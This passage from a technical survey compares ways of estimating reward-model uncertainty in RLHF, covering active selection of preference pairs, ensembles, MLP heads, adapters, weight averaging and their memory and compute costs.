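They represented uncertainty with an *epistemic neural network*, which takes an extra input called the epistemic index. Each value of the index gives a different plausible reward function. An ensemble is a simple example, with the member's number as the index. Their ensemble had ten MLP heads on the frozen Gemini Nano model. Each head had two layers of 128 units and a penalty that pulled its weights towards their random initial values.

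A reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro simulated the raters. Given the same pair twice, it chose the same response about 62% of the time, as often as two raters would agree if 75% of all raters preferred the same response. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested what the heads had learned by using them to pick the best of 100 new responses.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the quality that random pairs reached after 30,000. It also did much better than the best rule found for a single head, which favours high-scoring responses. Infomax, with the same ten heads, did well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. This may be because, as in the example above, it picks pairs for the information they provide, whether or not that helps find good responses.

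The ten heads predicted individual comparisons about as well as a single head, but were much better at predicting several related comparisons jointly. This fits the argument in the 2022 paper by Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues that testing one input at a time can miss the benefit of an ensemble.

Liu and colleagues updated the policy during labeling, so the responses improved as labels arrived. They trained Pythia policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize TL;DR posts. Their reward ensemble had 20 MLP heads on a separate, frozen 0.4-billion-parameter model. For each prompt, their combined rule chose a pair from 20 responses. It reached the same win rates as random pairs from the current policy with a half to a fifth of the labels.

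Part of this gain came from extra training data, because after a short initial period the heads supplied about 30% of the preferences used to train the policy. But a test with the 1-billion-parameter policy isolated the effect of choosing pairs with the heads. It compared two versions that both trained the heads and used them for best-of-n at the end, and the version that also used them to choose pairs did better.

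The main experiments had no label noise, because the simulated rater always chose the response that a reward model scored higher. This meant a selection rule couldn't waste labels on pairs that raters disagree on. The method also did best when GPT-4o mini gave the labels, which is a somewhat more realistic test.

Liu and colleagues also compared three rules for choosing pairs, with everything else fixed. When only the final policy counted, their combined rule did best, followed by picking the pair with the most uncertain margin, then double Thompson sampling. When the quality of the responses shown during training also counted, as it would in a live service, double Thompson sampling did best and picking the most uncertain pair did worst.

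The two studies rank double Thompson sampling and uncertainty-based selection in opposite orders, probably because they used the labels differently. Dwaracherla and colleagues trained only the heads. Liu and colleagues also trained the policy on the chosen pairs, and they suggest that two equally good responses provide a weak training signal.

### A tenfold saving and a thousandfold forecast

The same group at Google DeepMind scaled up its approach in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), using Gemma models with 9 billion parameters for the policy and the reward model's backbone. Their epistemic neural network had 100 ensemble members, each combining a fixed random MLP with a trainable one. They trained a separate MLP head together with the backbone to supply the reward, but kept the ensemble's updates from changing the backbone. For each prompt, infomax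 picked two of 16 responses, and a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the rater.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. Only part of this tenfold gain comes from the ensemble. The offline baseline collected all its labels on responses from the starting policy, while the method updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. It also added a small positive constant to the policy's training signal, which prevented a collapse that Asghari and colleagues had seen in earlier online methods.

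A better test of the ensemble is to compare Infomax with the paper's online version that has no ensemble. That version had the same updates and the same constant but picked two of the 16 responses at random. Infomax beat it too, but the paper doesn't report how many fewer labels Infomax needed.

The abstract also forecasts a thousandfold gain at a million labels. The forecast assumes that the win rate after n labels follows

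w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b),

with separate values of a and b for each method. Under this formula, the gain grows as n^(b₁/b₂ − 1), where b₁ belongs to the new method and b₂ to the baseline. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold gain at a million requires b₁ to be about 2.2 times b₂. The forecast also requires the baseline's curve to hold up to a billion labels, 5,000 times more than the experiment used. It is best treated as a conjecture.

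### Which explanations experiments have tested

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Ensemble | Pairs | Raters | Fewer labels than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Full copies, 417 million parameters | Fixed pool | People | No significant saving |
| Melo and colleagues, BALD only | MLP heads, 7-billion backbone | Fixed pool | People | None on TL;DR |
| Melo and colleagues, BAL-PM | MLP heads, 7-billion backbone | Fixed pool | People | 33% on TL;DR |
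| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 10 MLP heads, Gemini Nano | New, from a fixed model | Simulated | About 90% |
| Liu and colleagues | 20 MLP heads, 0.4-billion backbone | New, from the current policy | Simulated | 50–80% |
| Asghari and colleagues | 100 MLP heads, 9-billion backbone | New, from the current policy | Simulated | Over 90%, including other changes |

A larger backbone doesn't seem to be the explanation. Melo and colleagues repeated their experiment with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, and BALD still did no better than random selection on TL;DR. Liu and colleagues found large savings with a backbone slightly smaller than the models in the 2022 study.

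The acquisition rule matters, since all three 2024 studies varied it while keeping the same kind of ensemble, and their results changed. But Gleave and Irving tried both a variance rule and a form of Thompson sampling, and neither helped. Melo and colleagues attribute that result to choosing redundant comparisons. This may be part of the reason, but Gleave and Irving chose each comparison to label from only 16 random candidates, which should have limited near-duplicates.

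The use of newly written responses may be the most important difference, but no experiment here has isolated its effect. In the table, every experiment with new responses used simulated raters, and every experiment with a fixed pool used human raters. A direct test would keep the raters and heads the same and have the rule choose from existing pairs in one condition and from new responses in the other.

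New responses could help because two random responses to a prompt often say nearly the same thing, and a rule with many pairs to choose from can avoid these near-duplicates. Asghari and colleagues found that, for a request to classify the sentiment of a comment, infomax favoured the pair "positive" and "Neutral." over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

This choice came before the heads had been trained on any labels. For linear heads with independent random weights, the variance of the margin is proportional to the squared distance between the two embeddings, so infomax would roughly pick the two responses whose embeddings are farthest apart. Choosing pairs directly by this distance might provide some of the savings without an ensemble. None of the three studies with new responses used this method as a baseline.

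Randomized priors are another untested explanation. All three of those studies used them, either as fixed random networks or as a pull towards each head's starting weights, and none reports a run without them. Melo and colleagues needed fewer labels with what appears to be an ordinary ensemble of heads, so the priors are probably not essential.

### Changing only the ensemble

None of these studies compares full copies, adapters and heads under the same acquisition rule. Dwaracherla and colleagues varied the number of heads under double Thompson sampling and found little improvement beyond about ten.

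Melo and colleagues come closest to comparing designs. MC dropout, used as the source of disagreement, did best among their additional baselines but worse than BAL-PM. That comparison is uneven because BAL-PM also had the diversity bonus. Dropout improved with the same bonus, but they don't discuss whether it then matched the heads.

Full copies would be the most informative addition because they could disagree about distinctions that a frozen embedding misses, but they would make active learning much slower. Melo and colleagues were able to retrain their ensemble about 75 times per run because they had computed the backbone's embeddings once in advance.

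## What each design costs in memory, training and scoring

The designs differ in how much memory and training time they need, and a design that saves memory doesn't always save time. Memory depends on how many weights the developer stores, and time depends mostly on how often a response passes through a backbone.

This example uses a backbone with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The prompt has 200 tokens and the response has 300.

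### Parameters and passes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues give formulas for the number of parameters. If the backbone has M parameters, a linear head L and an adapter A, then k members need k(M + L) as full copies, M + kL as linear heads and M + kL + kA as adapters. For the example:

- A linear head has 4,096 weights, so five have 20,480.
- An MLP head with two layers of 128 units has 4,096 · 128 + 128 · 128 + 128 weights and 257 biases, about 541,000 parameters in all. Twenty have 10.8 million.
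- A rank-16 adapter on two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in every layer has 2 · 32 · 16 · (4,096 + 4,096) weights, or 8.4 million. Eight have 67 million.
- A Bayesian linear head stores a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 16.8 million entries, more than all twenty MLP heads.

The table's unit of work is one forward pass, which sends one prompt and response through the backbone. Training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much work. Half of that work carries the gradient of the loss back through the layers, and the other half computes the gradients for the weights. Full fine-tuning takes about 3 units per response. An adapter takes about 2, because the backbone's weights aren't updated, and a head on a frozen backbone takes about 1.

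| Design | Stored parameters | Memory at 16 bits | Training work per response | Scoring work per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3 | 1 |
| Five full copies | 35 billion | 70 GB | 15 | 5 |
| Five linear heads, frozen backbone | 7 billion + 20,480 | 14 GB + 41 KB | 1 | 1 |
| Twenty MLP heads, frozen backbone | 7 billion + 10.8 million | 14 GB + 22 MB | 1 | 1 |
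| Bayesian linear head | 7 billion + 16.8 million | 14 GB + 34 MB | 1 | 1 |
| Eight LoRA adapters | 7 billion + 67 million | 14 GB + 134 MB | 16 | 8 |
| Twenty dropout masks, ordinary reward head | 7 billion | 14 GB | 3 | 1 |
| Twenty dropout masks, DPO reward | 14 billion, with the reference model | 28 GB | 4 | 2.2 |

The training figures are for one pass over the comparisons. With a frozen backbone, they stay at about 1 no matter how many passes the heads are trained for.

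Five bootstrapped copies need as much memory as five ordinary ones. If each member gives every comparison a weight of 0 or 2, it can skip the roughly half with weight 0, which halves the training work. A pretraining ensemble also matches the second row once its backbones exist. Fine-tuning on 62,000 comparisons processes about 62 million tokens if each prompt and response together have 500 tokens, but pretraining a backbone on 2 trillion tokens takes about 32,000 times as much work. A developer can avoid that work only by finding suitable checkpoints.

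### Adapters save memory but not time

Zhai and colleagues chose adapters over separate reward models because they are "more parameter-effective". In the example, each extra adapter adds 17 MB, while each extra full copy adds 14 GB. But an adapter changes the inputs to all later layers, so each ensemble member needs its own pass through the backbone. Eight adapters therefore take longer than five full copies to score a response, and about as long to train.

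Training memory is where adapters help most. Full fine-tuning with Adam, the usual optimizer, commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's records, or 112 GB for this model. An adapter needs the 14 GB backbone and about 0.13 GB for itself. (Both figures leave out the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass.)

*RewardUQ* used adapters only on backbones of up to 4 billion parameters, although its machine had four GPUs with 378 GB of memory in total. A backbone of that size with eight adapters takes up little more than 8 GB, so storing the weights can't have been the obstacle, and the time needed to run them probably was.

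A developer can reduce scoring time by adapting only the later layers, but the adapters can then recover only distinctions that survive the earlier ones. With adapters in the last 8 of the 32 layers, all eight members share the first 24. Scoring then takes 24 + 8 · 8 = 88 layer computations instead of 256, or 2.75 passes instead of 8. The Laplace method around a single adapter takes about two passes, one forward and one backward, because it needs a gradient for every response.

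Full copies of the reward model don't always have to be in memory together. The developer can train them one after another and, for best-of-n, score all the responses with one copy before loading the next. PPO needs a combined reward for each batch before it can update the policy, so the developer has to keep all the copies loaded or swap them in and out of memory at every step. This requirement stopped Zhang, Chen and colleagues from running PPO with full copies.

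With the minimum rule, best-of-n can also skip some scoring, because a response's minimum can't exceed its score from the first member. If the best minimum so far is 2.0, the developer can discard every response that the first member scores below 2.0 without running the other members. The selected response is the same as with full scoring. Reinforcement learning can't use this shortcut because it needs a reward for every response.

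### Repeating only the last layer

Heads take so little computation that the number of members hardly matters. Embeddings for both responses in 62,000 comparisons fit into about 1 GB. Once the developer has stored them, training all twenty MLP heads for one pass over the comparisons takes about as much arithmetic as running a single response through the backbone. This makes it practical, even with a large backbone, to search over 27 combinations of settings, as *RewardUQ* did for its MLP heads.

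Embeddings can't be reused if the backbone trains together with the heads, because they keep changing. Joint training still takes much less work than training separate copies. Ahmed and colleagues trained three heads with a shared backbone in one pass over the data, but used nine passes in total for three full copies. At scoring time, the heads share a single forward pass through the backbone, as they would if it were frozen.

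Dropout before an ordinary reward head takes even less computation than MLP heads, since each mask repeats only 4,096 multiplications. Dropout before a language model's output layer takes far more. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that layer has 131 million weights, and computing the DPO reward requires applying it to all 300 response tokens under every mask. Twenty masks add about 0.2 forward passes, or slightly more than one with a vocabulary of 150,000, which is closer to that of recent models.

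The DPO reward also needs the response's probability under the reference model, which takes another 14 GB and another pass. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty already computes this probability under the policy's starting model. If that model is also the DPO reference, the developer can reuse the result, and the 2.2 passes in the table fall to about 1.2.

### Measured times and the rest of the run

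Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models built on TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. On the same GPU, one reward model scored a batch of 32 sequences, each 520 tokens long, in 382 milliseconds. An ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds, or 4.04 times as long. The single model took about one hour to train and the ensemble about four. In this test, training and scoring time both grew in proportion to the number of full copies. Putting each copy on its own GPU could shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce total GPU time.

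If time also grows in proportion to model size, a 7-billion-parameter model on that GPU would take about 76 milliseconds per response. Five full copies would take 0.38 seconds, and eight adapters would take 0.61 seconds.

How much this matters depends on the rest of the run. Reinforcement learning also has to generate the responses and train the policy. If scoring with one reward model takes a share s of the total time, K full copies make the run longer by a factor of

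1 + (K − 1) · s.

Five copies would make it 1.2 times as long if s were 5% and 1.8 times as long if s were 20%. Fu and Xue timed the reward models separately, so their measurements don't give a value for s.

Generation is slow because the policy writes one token at a time, and the GPU has to read all of the policy's weights from memory for each token. For a 7-billion-parameter policy and a GPU that reads 2 terabytes per second, this takes at least 7 milliseconds per token, or 2.1 seconds for 300 tokens. Scoring the response with five copies of the reward model would add much less time.

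Scoring takes a larger share of the total time when responses are generated in batches. A GPU can generate 32 responses together and read the weights once per step for all of them, but the scoring work grows with every response. At the rate above, scoring 32 responses would take 2.4 seconds with one reward model and 12 seconds with five. Real generation takes longer than the 2.1-second minimum, partly because a batch isn't finished until its longest response is. Even so, an ensemble's scoring time may not be negligible compared with generation time when batches are large.

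### Averaging the members' weights

A developer who wants only a better average score can merge the members into one model. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several reward models from the same pretrained model and then averages their weights. Each member still needs its own training run, but scoring takes the memory and time of one model.

For linear heads on a frozen backbone, averaging the weights gives exactly the average score, because the score is linear in the weights. For deep networks fine-tuned from a shared starting point, it gives approximately the average score, because the members stay close together and the score is roughly linear in the weights near that point. In general, though, the average of two good deep networks can be useless. Ramé and colleagues note that the method fails for networks trained from scratch, so it cannot merge a pretraining ensemble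 or models from different families.

The members differed in data order, learning rate and dropout rate, and started from different checkpoints of one earlier fine-tuning run. A linear head was first trained on the frozen model to avoid using random heads, the usual source of diversity in a fine-tuning ensemble. A random head would distort the backbone early in training and make the members harder to average.

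When Ramé and colleagues flipped a quarter of the training labels, the merged model reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble did and was more accurate on summaries from new policies. They explain this with a simplified two-layer model in which each run learns a feature with probability p. The feature affects a run's score only if the backbone extracts it and the head uses it. Both happen in a share p of the runs, so averaging the runs' scores in an ensemble gives the feature a weight of p. Merging averages the two layers separately, so the feature gets a weight of p in each layer and p² overall. A feature that one run in five learns therefore gets a weight of 0.2 in the ensemble but only 0.04 in the merged model.

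A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight whether the runs are ensembled or merged. This helps if the feature is real but hurts if it is a shared bias. Suppose all the runs learn to reward length and half of them learn to detect factual errors. Length then has twice the weight of factual errors in an ensemble and four times the weight in the merged model. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that their method would probably reproduce a reliance on length if every member had it.

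They tested the method on TL;DR summaries, with a prompted PaLM model supplying the preference labels. A policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single reward model. The same PaLM model judged these comparisons, so the win rate doesn't measure whether its preferences were right. The ensemble baseline had only two members "for computational reasons", which makes the comparison with six averaged models uneven. But averaging two models also gave higher rewards than an ensemble of two, as measured by a larger reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking but didn't improve the best result.

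Merging the members into one model removes the spread between their scores. The three members at the start of this comparison had margins of 1.5, −1.8 and 0.6, and a merged model would give a margin of about 0.1, with no sign that they disagreed. Ramé and colleagues list this as a limitation, and point to the earlier finding that the plain mean often does as well as rules that use the spread. That is a reasonable defence for someone who only needs a reward, but a merged model can't be used to flag uncertain rewards or to choose comparisons by disagreement.

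A developer who merges the members into one model can still measure some of their disagreement by keeping the originals on disk. If the merged model supplies the reward, having five original members score a random 1% of the responses adds an average of 0.05 forward passes per response. This sample is enough to track the average spread during training, but not to penalize individual responses.

### Merging experts inside one model

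Fu and Xue merge parts of a single network instead of whole reward models. They start from a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies of its feed-forward layers, the parts of each block that process each token separately. One copy, the shared expert, is always active and has a weight of 0.75. For each token, a small network called a router selects two, four or six of the other seven copies, and the selected copies split the remaining 0.25.

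After training this model on preferences, Fu and Xue average the eight experts in each layer into one. They keep the shared expert's weight at 0.75 and set the other weights with a short calibration on 1,000 comparisons. The merged model has the original architecture. It took about two hours to train, compared with four hours for the four-member ensemble, and scored a batch in 382 milliseconds, the same as an ordinary reward model. Without the merge, scoring took 2.39 times as long.

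Fu and Xue compared policies trained with PPO, using GPT-4.1 nano as the judge. Their version with six active experts won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean of the four-member ensemble, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The version with four active experts won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. The method seems to have roughly matched the ensemble's average with a quarter of the scoring time. Its advantage over a single reward model was larger, and with six experts it won 36.4% of those comparisons and lost 21.3%.

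The accuracy results are harder to trust because some of the baselines did worse than chance. On comparisons about harmlessness, an ordinary reward model built on Qwen2.5-0.5B was right 38.6% of the time. The merged version with six experts was right 50.8% of the time, which is much better but still about chance.

In this method, the experts combine their outputs within each layer, so the model gives a single score even before the merge. The method of Ramé and colleagues has a spread of scores until its models are merged.

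### One larger model for the same work

Scoring a response with five copies of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as scoring it with one 35-billion-parameter model. If the larger model makes fewer errors than the ensemble's average score, the only reason to use the ensemble is the spread of its scores, which serves as an uncertainty estimate. Ramé and colleagues similarly call ensembles incompatible with the trend towards larger reward models, which consistently perform better.

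Neither they nor Fu and Xue tested a larger single model that uses as much compute for scoring as an ensemble. *RewardUQ* covers many model sizes but doesn't match compute between designs.

The T5 experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues allow a rough comparison between an ensemble and a single larger model, though they weren't designed for it. Five 220-million-parameter models together have 1.4 times as many parameters as one 770-million-parameter model, and five 770-million-parameter models have 1.3 times as many as one 3-billion-parameter model. Testing both pairings on two tasks gives four best-of-n comparisons. The single larger model beat the fine-tuning ensemble in all four, by 0.3 to 9.2 points, and the pretraining ensemble in three, once by only 0.3 points.

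The AdvPO paper compares one larger reward model with three smaller ones, and its results suggest the same conclusion, though the two setups also measured uncertainty differently.

These results favour the larger model, but they don't count the pretraining it requires. Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that an ensemble avoids that pretraining. The argument is weaker for a developer who can download a pretrained model of the right size, such as one of the Qwen3 models in *RewardUQ*, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It still applies to a developer who already has the largest suitable model, or whose GPUs can't hold a larger one.

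A larger model can still provide an uncertainty estimate, since twenty MLP heads or a Bayesian linear head add almost nothing to its scoring time. The most useful test would therefore compare five full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with one model of about 35 billion parameters that has such heads. The five copies could still do better if disagreement between separate backbones reveals errors that heads on one embedding don't reveal.
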